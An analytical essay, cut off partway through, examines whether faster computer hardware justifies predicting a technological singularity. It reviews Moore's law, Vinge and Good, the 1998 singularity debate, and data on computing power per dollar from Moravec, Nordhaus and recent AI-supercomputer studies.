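# Would a sustained acceleration in computer hardware justify predicting a technological singularity?

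## The argument from faster computers to a singularity

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast, or is driven by minds so much greater than ours, that the ordinary course of human history ends. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a period will probably come, and its proponents usually expect it within decades. One of the most popular arguments for the hypothesis starts from computer hardware. A fixed sum of money buys far more computing power each year, and in the late 1990s some writers noticed that this growth itself seemed to be speeding up. They argued that growth of this kind leads to a singularity. Others thought the trend was too weak a basis for so large a prediction and wanted to wait for better evidence.

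The dispute is about minds and economies as well as chips, and someone could be right about chips while being wrong about the other two.

### Doubling times and Moore's law

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. If computing power starts at C and has a doubling time of T years, then after t years it is C × 2^(t/T). After a decade, a buyer gets about 32 times as much computing for the same money if the doubling time is two years, about 100 times as much if it is 18 months, and about 1,000 times as much if it is one year.

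Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, however short the doubling time. It accelerates in absolute terms, since each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, and its curve bends upward on an ordinary graph. But its proportional rate is constant, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten. The acceleration that the late-1990s writers had in mind is a shrinking doubling time, say from two years to 18 months to one year. That growth is super-exponential, and its curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale.

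Most talk about doubling in computing goes back to Gordon Moore. In 1965 Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a short magazine article about how many components (mostly transistors) engineers should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the chip's fixed cost over more of them, but with too many, too many chips come out defective. Moore observed that the number that made each component cheapest had roughly doubled every year, and he guessed that it would keep doing so for another ten years, reaching about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975, having co-founded Intel, he expected the pace to slow within a few years to one doubling every two years. This revision is a little awkward for talk of acceleration because it lengthened the doubling time.

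The 18-month figure often attributed to Moore comes from his Intel colleague David House, who estimated that chip performance would double faster than the component count because transistors were also getting faster. By the 1990s writers were using "Moore's law" for almost any steady doubling in computing. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, gives it as a doubling of processor speed roughly every 18 months, whereas Moore described component counts and gave a different doubling time. Others use the term for hardware progress, the growth in the computing power that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. For decades the loose usage did little harm, because smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and so all these quantities rose together. In the mid-2000s, however, processor clock speeds levelled off while component counts kept climbing. All these quantities also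 differ from total computing power, the computing capacity in use worldwide, which also grows when people spend more on computers.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, reported that the most recent data points lay somewhat above the line that Moore's law predicts, but he did not infer a singularity from this. He thought extrapolation beyond 15 years was very uncertain because chip makers would need a new type of technology by then. He gave better than even odds that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, would exist within 40 years, but he was counting on neuroscience as well as on chips. His caution about the trend seems right, since a few points above a line may be the start of a steeper line or may be scatter. His example of a recent landmark was a special-purpose machine at the University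 of Tokyo that had passed a trillion operations per second, and one record machine for one kind of calculation is weak evidence of how much computing a dollar buys in general.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The idea of a singularity is older than the hardware argument. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made it famous. He began speaking about it in the 1980s and set it out in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. The paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge 1993), traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical change and its effect on how people live. To von Neumann, the change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought that von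 Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, only very fast, whereas Vinge himself considered the arrival of minds greater than human ones essential.

He took that part from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that people would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but they did not. His argument relies on intelligent machines designing better ones, so if it holds at all, it would hold even if chips had stopped getting cheaper.

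Vinge used progress in computer hardware to predict when superhuman intelligence would appear. He listed four ways it might do so: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so together with their users, links between people and machines so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Hardware, he wrote, had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended in 2026.

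Predicting a date from a steady hardware trend requires a target level of computing power. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level machine intelligence before hardware was as powerful as a human brain, and he guessed that the software would take so many false starts that the hardware would have to be well past that point. He reported a range of views on the remaining gap from a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a gap of a thousand takes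 about 15 years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about 50. Even at a constant doubling rate, the predicted date therefore varies by about 35 years depending on how much computing neurons are assumed to do.

Vinge saw this, and he drew a consequence that later versions of the argument tend to omit. If the pessimists about neurons were right, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further improvements. There would be very powerful machines and a golden age of gadgets, but then progress would end. He therefore expected that, past a certain point, hardware progress would require the intelligence it was supposed to produce.

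He argues by analogy that everything speeds up afterwards. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, which limits its speed. Humans can run through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that could run such simulations much faster again would have roughly the advantage over us that we have over other animals, and it could work on making a still more intelligent machine.

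Nothing in this chain requires hardware to accelerate. A constant doubling time will do, so long as it lasts until the target.

### The discussion of 1998

By the late 1990s, the people who argued most about singularities were transhumanists, who expect technology to change human beings and mostly look forward to it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* calls them a "fractious quasi-utopian movement". Many of them met on the Extropians email list, which had formed around a Californian group of that name. The *Journal of Transhumanism* started in 1998, and its first volume included a paper by Moravec on when computer hardware would match the human brain. The economist Robin Hanson, then a health policy fellow at Berkeley, wrote "Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?" for the same journal.

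Hanson found most discussion of the singularity frustrating because it never stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he therefore limited the discussion to Vinge's concept and invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each of them, and anyone could join in on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long were invited but did not comment. Those who did were mostly science fiction writers and transhumanists. Eight of the thirteen appear again in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a chapter of the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

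The original thirteen contributions to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection Hanson posted, differ on what a singularity is. Bostrom, one of the thirteen contributors, separated three claims: that technological progress will at some point become extremely fast (verticality), that people will create minds far superior to their own (superintelligence), and that nobody before a certain point can know much about what happens after it (unpredictability). He wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but asked whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, either there was no singularity or there was one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom granted that the question is purely verbal, but he wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another.

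He also thought that the claim of unpredictability was probably false and should not be part of the definition. If we could know nothing about the world after a singularity, we could not tell how our present actions would affect it, so we would have no reason to try to steer towards a good one. He thought some things were predictable enough. For instance, a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and if several of them competed, economic reasoning should apply to some of their behaviour.

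The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg had sorted the meanings differently, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported his scheme in his own comment. Sandberg's Transcension is humanity's transformation into something wholly different, whether by augmentation or by copying minds into computers. His Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we cannot predict or understand much, which is close to Bostrom's unpredictability. Sandberg also pictures progress as an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and his Inflexion Point is the moment when progress is fastest. People living then would see technology change faster than ever before, which fits verticality, but growth would slow afterwards. Two forecasters could therefore both predict "a singularity in 2030" while one expects growth to be speeding up in 2040 and the other expects it to be slowing down.

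Eliezer Yudkowsky, the keenest believer of the thirteen contributors, defined the singularity as runaway positive feedback in which smarter minds build still smarter minds. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, thought Vinge's version required machines to come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered, and he regarded that as highly questionable.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims, that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. He thus kept superintelligence and a mild form of unpredictability, though he admitted to an intuition in favour of the strong form. He demoted verticality to "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He also denied, more than once, that he meant anything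 would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, where it means a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. When Peter McCluskey complained that the mathematical sound of the word encouraged silly interpretations, Vinge agreed that this was probably its greatest weakness.

This matters for the hardware argument because some people do invoke infinite growth. If a doubling time shrinks fast enough, the formula for the growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians also call such a date a singularity, though "divergence" is a safer name. Vinge's reply does not justify treating a divergence as a technological singularity, though the two are easy to confuse.

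In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson tried to get a checkable claim from Vinge by restating his analogy about simulations as a rule that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved. Hanson argued that if progress means economic growth, this rule has two immediate problems. Growth rates rose enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while the processors involved, human brains, ran no faster. Over the following century, computers became vastly faster without much increase in growth.

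Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, defended Vinge. He suggested that computers might be too weak to matter until they passed some threshold. If trends continued, they would make up most of the world's combined brainpower and computing power within a few decades. If their programs were also as good as human thinking, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow as fast as computing power. Hanson called this plausible but doubted that it was Vinge's view. He estimated that this ability would double perhaps every two years, and was not sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge described. It would be very fast by historical standards, since the world economy then took well over a decade to double. But Vinge had written in 1993 of a transformed world "a month or two" after the event, or perhaps a day or two.

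Vinge joined the discussion on the list on 16 September. He repeated his two points and said that they left quite open what the world would be like afterwards. He distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the change is sudden, from a soft one, in which it is gradual, and allowed that there might be no singularity. He ranked a very hard takeoff first and put second an outcome in which no singularity occurs because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of very large systems.

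Hanson gave up the same day. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to go with it, but he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would come and how quickly the changes would follow, but these were not part of his concept, and Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them.

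Hanson's complaint is right on the main point, though a bit hard on Vinge, who gave a dated forecast and a reason for it in 1993 and named symptoms to watch for in 1998. The claim that superhuman intelligence is plausible and would be hard to understand is close to unfalsifiable. Claims about how soon and how fast it would happen could be tested, but Vinge left them out of his definition. People turn to hardware trends to support those claims.

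### The argument in four premises

None of the participants wrote the hardware argument out in full. Put together from what they did write, in its strongest version, it runs like this:

1. Hardware progress is accelerating: the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles at shorter and shorter intervals.
2. The acceleration will continue, because better computers help people to design better computers.
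3. Enough computing power will bring machine intelligence, first at the human level and then beyond it.
4. Machine intelligence will make technological progress explosive.

If all four are true, a singularity is coming, probably soon. But they differ considerably in what they support and in how much the conclusion depends on them.

Premise 1 is a statement about the past. On its own, it doesn't support a "singularity" in any sense of the word. At most, it describes one industry in which speeds have been increasing at a growing rate.

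Premise 2 turns that record into a forecast and supports verticality, but only for computers. It posits a feedback loop, a process whose output speeds up the process itself, and if the loop is strong enough, the result is mathematical divergence. Hanson and Yudkowsky later disputed whether it is strong enough. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, attacked the practice of projecting a trend without explaining what causes it. He wrote that Moore's observation is no more a law than the explosive growth of the human population turned out to be. He recalled working out with his small son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Sandberg thought that the industry's expectations drive Moore's law, along with the spread of computers into new uses and software that uses whatever power is available. Bostrom had likewise noted that chip companies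 rely on the law when making decisions about releasing new chips. If so, the trend is partly a schedule that the industry keeps to, and Sandberg pointed out that the forces behind it could weaken after a delay or shift in another direction, such as many processors working in parallel. None of these causes is the loop in premise 2, and although they would explain a steady doubling, they would hardly explain a shrinking doubling time.

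Premise 3 moves the argument from hardware to intelligence, and it supports a singularity in the sense of superintelligence. Bostrom (1998) defends the premise in the usual way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He estimates the processing power of the human brain, works out when hardware will reach it, and then considers where the software might come from. He concluded that there was a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century.

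Premise 3 also justifies looking at computers. Chislenko had observed that people always focus on whichever quantity is about to peak. They focused first on population, then on energy consumption when population growth slowed, and then on expansion into space when growth in energy consumption slowed too. They moved on to computer memory and speed before expansion into space had any chance to slow. Vinge conceded the pattern but thought that computing was different, because powerful computation has a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence and oil does not. That is a fair answer, but it depends entirely on the connection. Without it, rising processor speeds are no better a reason to predict a singularity than earlier growth in population or energy consumption.

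Premise 4 supports verticality in the full sense, for technology in general and not only for computers. Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's analogy with natural selection both fall under this premise. The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level machines would come but rejected this premise. He expected a "Surge" rather than a singularity, because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

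None of the four supports the claim of unpredictability. That conclusion requires a further claim about what minds like ours can understand, such as Vinge's that humans among superhumans would be like goldfish among humans. No measurement of hardware is evidence for or against such a claim.

The conclusion therefore depends on premises 3 and 4. Bostrom and Vinge came close to saying so when they discussed nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom. Bostrom thought that nanotechnology without superintelligence would make progress very fast by the standards of the day but would not produce a singularity, because human designers could not keep up with what it made possible. Vinge agreed and expected progress as a whole to level off in that case. The same should be true of very fast computers that never become intelligent.

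Premises 1 and 2 mainly add speed, and they add a surprising amount. If the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, a thousandfold improvement takes just under 10 years, compared with 15 under steady doubling. A ten-billionfold improvement takes about 14 and a half years, compared with 50. For someone who accepts both premises, it therefore matters little which of the workshop's estimates of the brain was correct, because even the most pessimistic one delays the date by less than five years, but it matters a great deal for someone who accepts only a steady trend. However, reaching a ten-billionfold improvement that quickly requires the doubling time to keep shrinking through 33 doublings in a row, until computing power is doubling about every three weeks. Premise 2 is the assumption that this shrinking continues, and a few data points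 above a line are far from enough to establish it.

Later writers have mostly stopped relying on the first two premises. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens by setting aside "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" and the various notions called the singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving artificial agents will soon exceed the average person's intelligence by several orders of magnitude. This amounts to premises 3 and 4 without the claims about hardware. Premise 1 still has an advantage, because it is the only one of the four that someone in 1998 could have checked with a list of machines, their dates and their prices.

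## Measuring whether hardware progress has accelerated

Premise 1, the claim that hardware progress is accelerating, is hard to check against a list of machines because computers can be measured in several ways. Over some periods, progress has sped up on one measure and slowed down on another.

### Which quantity to measure

Moore's component count is a good guide to how finely manufacturers can pattern silicon, but it leaves out the chip's price and speed. Many computer buyers in the 1990s looked at the speed of a single processor, often judging it by clock speed, the number of ticks per second that pace its work, although processors also differ in how much they do per tick. Computing power per dollar, the measure of hardware progress, accounts for both speed and price. Operators of very large machines also care about computing power per watt, because a site's electricity supply can limit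 them before their budget does. Total computing power rises whenever someone buys another machine, even if the hardware is no better.

Bostrom pointed out that anyone could get a faster supercomputer without new technology by using twice as many chips. This would double both the speed record and the cost, leaving computing power per dollar unchanged. Something like the reverse happened in artificial intelligence laboratories between 1960 and 1990. According to Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold over those years, but a typical AI program still ran at about one million instructions per second (MIPS) at the end because laboratories had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to machines costing thousands.

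In 1998, Bostrom proposed restating Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. There was confusion over whether the law was about components or speed, and he thought designers might find ways of adding computing power other than shrinking transistors. By August 2000 he had an example in Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was working on that was to perform over a thousand trillion operations per second by running a great many processors side by side, none of them dramatically fast. He wrote that the amount of computing someone can buy for, say, 100 million dollars is what matters for guessing when superintelligence might arrive.

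This seems the right choice, because the later premises concern how much computing people can assemble, and a budget limits that more directly than the speed of any one chip does. It still has a limitation, since many processors help only with work that divides well among them. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), Moravec described trying to run a robot-mapping program in 1992 on a machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation, because passing data between the processors took up so much of the time.

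### The evidence of the 1990s

Moravec had the right kind of data. His table, which has about 150 entries by his count, gives speeds in MIPS and prices in 1997 dollars for everything from hand calculation in 1892 to a personal computer of 1997. He estimated that the computing power a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold, or a doubling every two years, between 1940 and 1980. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His points curve upward on a logarithmic chart, and he thought the doubling time might shrink further.

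Bostrom gave nearly the same sequence, with a doubling time of two years until about 1982, then 18 months, and as little as 12 months indicated by the most recent data. But in a note to the same paper he described a different history, in which the doubling time started at one year in the 1960s, lengthened to two and then returned to about one. Whether the trend looks like an acceleration or a slowdown followed by a recovery therefore depends on whether the record starts in 1975 or 1965. Bostrom's agreement with Moravec also provides less support than it appears to, because Bostrom cites no source for his doubling times and relied on Moravec elsewhere in the paper. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's well-known chart *Exponential Growth of Computing* has a similar limitation, since it lists Moravec's data among its sources.

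In the *Peer Commentary*, Sandberg objected to MIPS as a unit. He wrote that it is very sensitive to the test program and the chip's design. Instructions differ in how much work they do. Some processors have a few hundred different instructions, many of them elaborate, while others have a few dozen simple ones and must execute more of them to do the same job. The simpler chips can therefore score more MIPS without finishing sooner. Sandberg thought MIPS was useful for comparing similar machines running similar programs and doubted its usefulness for very different ones, but he accepted it for lack of anything better.

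Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a common notation. He took his figures for recent machines from standard suites of test programs, which exercise memory as well as calculation, and converted the scores to MIPS. For instance, he counted one point on the 1992 suite Spec-92 as 1 MIPS and one point on its 1995 successor as 40 MIPS. He said the scores from different suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

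An error of a factor of two, or one doubling, has little effect on Moravec's long-run result. There were about 20 doublings between 1940 and 1980, so one more or one fewer would change the doubling time from 24 months to 23 or 25. The same error matters much more over three years in the late 1990s. If computing power doubled every year, there would be three doublings in that period, and removing one would give a doubling time of 18 months. An error just within the range Moravec considered normal could therefore account for the entire supposed fall from 18 months to 12.

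The choice of dates also changes the doubling time calculated from Moravec's table. Between 1993 and 1996, the figure for each year's best machine rose from 11.3 to 88.4 MIPS per thousand dollars, a doubling every 12 months. Between 1994 and 1997, it rose from 31.6 to 119, a doubling every 19 months. Only seven of the machines date from after 1994, and only one from 1997.

The choice of starting year matters even more for the 1980s. The best figure was 0.02 in 1980 and 0.27 in 1982, thanks to the Commodore 64, a home computer that the table prices at 500 dollars. By 1990 it was 3.5. The doubling time for the decade is about 16 months measured from 1980, but about 26 months measured from 1982. From 1990 to 1997, it is between 16 and 17 months. The 1990s therefore show no acceleration if the 1980s are measured from 1980, but a large one if they are measured from 1982. Other rules besides picking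 the best machine are sensible, and Moravec's chart shows all the machines, but a real change from 18 months to 12 should still appear when the dates are moved by a year or two.

The recent part of the curve is also hard to rely on because the people compiling the data and the test programs both changed during the years when the doubling time was supposedly shrinking. In the caption to *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the chart as it appears in his book, Moravec credits a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University with the data for 1987 to 1994. Using students' data is not a problem in itself.

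### A longer series

The Yale economist William Nordhaus later did the same job more thoroughly in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which assembled speeds and prices for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. His cost of computing includes running costs as well as the purchase price, which he spreads over the machine's use with allowances for interest and depreciation. He found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion since 1850.

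Like Moravec, he had to chain different tests together. He rated early calculators by how fast they added, mid-century computers mainly by a formula that combines calculation speed with memory and other features, and recent computers by suites of test programs. To check the resulting index, he had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil by this direct test and 410 billion times as powerful by the chained index, so chaining the tests apparently introduced little error overall.

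Nordhaus estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each period of about ten years after 1945. He compounds his rates continuously, so a decline of 69 per cent a year halves the cost every year and doubles computing power per dollar. The last column below converts his rates into doubling times.

| Period | Fall in the cost of computing, per cent a year | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
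|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 14 months |

Moravec was right that progress was exceptionally fast in the years before 1997. But the table shows no steady shortening of the doubling time. After electronic computers arrived, the doubling time lengthened for four decades, dropped abruptly in the mid-1980s, then perhaps lengthened a little. Moravec's figure of two years for the 1950s to the 1970s is a fair average, but it hides the slowdown. Nordhaus could not find the cause of that slowdown.

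At the 1975–1985 rate, computing power per dollar doubles about three times in ten years, and at the 1985–1995 rate it doubles almost eleven times. The performance tests also changed in the mid-1980s, which could plausibly account for one of the extra doublings but hardly for seven or eight. A change in the mix of machines could explain more. In Moravec's table, a Commodore PET, a home computer from 1977, delivers about eight times as many MIPS per dollar as a VAX minicomputer of the same year, so adding many small computers to a dataset could add three doublings without any improvement in chips. That would still leave most of the difference unexplained, and buyers who could do their work on small computers did get more computing power per dollar by using them.

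The apparent slowing after 1995 is much less certain. Nordhaus's statistical test could not distinguish it from no change, and the choice of test program can produce differences of this size. When he and an assistant compared two suites on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months, performance per dollar improved by 24 per cent a year on one suite and 38 per cent on the other, equivalent to doubling times of about 35 and 22 months. Both estimates have wide margins of error because the period is so short, but the suites' makers could not explain the discrepancy when Nordhaus asked them about it. From 1992 to 2002, the gap between one of these suites and his own index was smaller, with doubling times of 16 and 13 months.

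The measured rate of progress also depends on whether one tracks the price of computers or of computing power. American government statistics had the quality-adjusted price of personal computers falling by about 29 per cent a year between 1990 and 2004, half the rate Nordhaus found for the price of computing power between 1990 and 2002. Nordhaus gives two reasons for the difference. The official indexes track the features and components of computers instead of their performance, and much of a modern computer does something other than compute. In late 2005, a Dell computer that sold for 809 dollars contained an Intel processor that sold for 218. Disks, cases and assembly were not getting cheaper nearly as fast as processors.

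### The end of rising clock speeds

Bostrom had warned in 2000 that the measures might diverge, and within about five years they did. For decades, shrinking transistors had made processors faster with almost no increase in heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A switching transistor draws power in proportion to its capacitance (the charge per volt needed to switch it), the square of its voltage, and how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k, they can cut the capacitance and the voltage by k and raise the frequency by k. Power per transistor then falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, total power stays the same, and the chip gets faster without running hotter.

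In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling at that pace, because transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which they switch on. At a constant voltage, the smaller capacitance only offsets the higher frequency, so each transistor draws as much power as before. Doubling the number of transistors in the same area would therefore double the heat. Intel cancelled a successor to its Pentium 4 processor in 2004 and turned to chips with two processors. Other manufacturers made the same change, holding clock speeds roughly level and using the extra transistors to do more things at once.

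Whether hardware progress appears to have accelerated can depend heavily on the measure used. In Nordhaus's data, the typical clock speed rose by about 4 per cent a year between the 1970s and the 1980s and by 30 per cent a year between the 1980s and the 1990s, which on its own would suggest a sharp acceleration. It was still rising by about 28 per cent a year between the 1990s and the early 2000s, when it reached 1.8 gigahertz. Twenty more years at that rate would have taken it to about 460 gigahertz, but desktop processors in the 2020s run at roughly 3 to 6 gigahertz. Component counts kept doubling about every two years, so they showed neither the acceleration in clock speed nor the halt.

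Moravec came to think that growth in computing power per dollar had slowed as well. In 2009 he wrote that "cost and size reductions have abated" since 1990, and put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS (quoted in Grace 2015, *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*). This is hard to reconcile with his 1998 paper, which placed the century's fastest doubling in the 1990s. The last 1997 machine he listed delivered 350 MIPS for just under 3,000 dollars. Going from 350 to 10,000 MIPS in 12 years means doubling about every two and a half years, and computing power per dollar grew faster than that because home computers also became cheaper.

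Katja Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, knew of no evidence of the slowdown. She estimated that computing was getting ten times cheaper roughly every four years, which means computing power per dollar was doubling about every 14 months. She also found that prices in 2015 were close to an extrapolation of Moravec's old chart. A billion operations per second cost about three dollars, and the extrapolated price was about one dollar. Converting Grace's price back into MIPS with the formula she uses shows that computing power per dollar had doubled about every 17 months on average since the last machine on Moravec's chart, so growth had not collapsed but was slower than a yearly doubling.

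Assessments of recent hardware progress may differ because they consider different hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* compares two collections of recent prices. One appears to cover only ordinary central processors and shows a sharp decline in its last few years. The other switches to graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, and stays fairly even. The even trend doesn't apply to programs that can't use a graphics processor, but it is the relevant one for modern AI, which runs mostly on such chips and their descendants.

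### Faster machines and bigger budgets

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues use a dataset of machines that companies and governments build for AI. They find that the performance of the leading machines has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. They count operations on 16-bit numbers, a short format that suits AI work. Comparisons over time need a fixed format because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so switching to them would look like progress.

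A leading machine gets faster both because chips improve and because its owner buys more of them. The nine-month doubling time therefore doesn't by itself show that chips are improving faster, although a sequence of two years, 18 months, 12 months and nine months would fit premise 1. Growth in the record speeds of supercomputers may have accelerated. According to Nordhaus, the fastest machine in the world went from 60 billion operations per second in June 1993 to 281 trillion in November 2006, doubling about every 13 months. The comparison with the nine-month figure is loose because the machines of those years did a different kind of calculation.

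Growth in performance is the product of growth in spending and growth in computing power per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the hardware cost of the leading machines grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. Dividing the annual growth in performance, a factor of 2.5, by 1.9 gives about 1.32, so a dollar bought roughly 32 per cent more computing power each year. Over five years the performance of the leading machine rises about 98-fold, with spending accounting for a factor of about 25 and better hardware for a factor of about four.

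On this estimate, hardware progress has a doubling time of about 30 months. Rounding in the published growth rates alone could put the figure anywhere from 26 to 36 months, still far from nine months. Progress at the estimated rate is slower than in any period after 1945 in Nordhaus's table except 1975–1985. The comparison calls for some caution because Nordhaus measured ordinary computers on ordinary tasks, and the price of an AI chip includes whatever profit the seller can get while chips are scarce. Still, after five years a fixed budget would buy about 41 times as much computing at Nordhaus's rate for 1985–1995, compared with four times as much at the estimated rate for AI hardware.

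Energy efficiency followed a similar pattern. Computing power per watt in the leading AI machines grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, doubling every 28 months, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. The machines' power consumption doubled every year. (Multiplying these two rates doesn't give exactly the growth rate of computing power, presumably because each rate comes from a separate fit.) The most powerful machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated 7 billion dollars and drew about 300 megawatts. If the trends held, the leading machine of June 2030 would cost 200 billion dollars and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that no existing industrial facility needs that much power and suggests that companies may spread the work over several sites.

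Spending can't nearly double every year for long. If it levelled off while chips kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time for the leading machines would lengthen from nine months to about 30 months. The present growth is real, and a forecast of how much computing AI developers will have in 2028 should include growth in spending, but it is poor evidence for premise 1.

### A procedure for declaring an acceleration

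Most of the mistakes above are avoidable. Before announcing that hardware progress has accelerated, a forecaster should do the following.

1. Fix the measure in advance. For premise 1 it should be computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, on a stated kind of work, with the same test and the same number format throughout. If a new kind of machine enters the data, such as the home computer or the graphics processor, the forecaster should also give the result without it.
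2. State the period, and compare it with an earlier period of similar length. Then move the start and end dates by a year or two. If the acceleration disappears, it came from the choice of dates.
3. Cover more than one generation of chips on each side of the supposed change, since a single good design can look like a new trend. The periods must also be long enough for the difference to exceed the error of measurement. After three years a quantity that doubles every 12 months is only one doubling ahead of a quantity that doubles every 18, so where tests can disagree by a factor of two, three years is too short.

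The claim of a 12-month doubling time in the late 1990s fails the second and third steps, at least on the data Moravec had. The nine-month figure for AI supercomputers fails the first. The mid-1980s jump probably passes, though there is some doubt about how much of it came from new kinds of machine. But premise 1 refers to "shorter and shorter" intervals, which requires at least two such jumps in a row. Nordhaus's series contains only one since electronic computers arrived.

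## Telling a faster exponential from growth that diverges

If the doubling time of computing power per dollar had fallen from two years to one and then kept falling, that would establish premise 1. But growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date, or it can follow a formula that reaches infinity in a particular year. These two kinds of growth look almost the same over a few decades of data, even though they lead to completely different forecasts.

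### Three ways a doubling time can behave

If T is the doubling time in years at a given moment, doublings accumulate at a rate of 1/T a year. The kind of growth depends on how T changes over time.

If the doubling time T is constant, growth is exponential. Cutting T from two years to one makes the line on a logarithmic chart steeper but still straight. On an ordinary graph, the point where an exponential curve seems to take off suddenly depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If the axis covers a range a thousand times larger, the apparent take-off comes about ten doublings later.

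The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this point in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. A bank account that pays 1 per cent a year grows exponentially and doubles about every 70 years. In his next post, Felten adds that nobody would call this a "wealth explosion", and that a much higher rate doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Computing power grew by about 60 per cent a year for decades, roughly ten-billionfold in all. He considers this a big deal, but thinks it left the nature of human existence much the same. Steady doubling could still carry computers past some threshold that matters, as Vinge expected, but the date of the singularity would then depend on where that threshold lies.

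If T halves at fixed intervals, growth is double exponential. The rate of doublings grows exponentially, so computing power soon becomes enormous. But it never becomes infinite, because halving T never brings it to zero, and only finitely many doublings have happened by any date.

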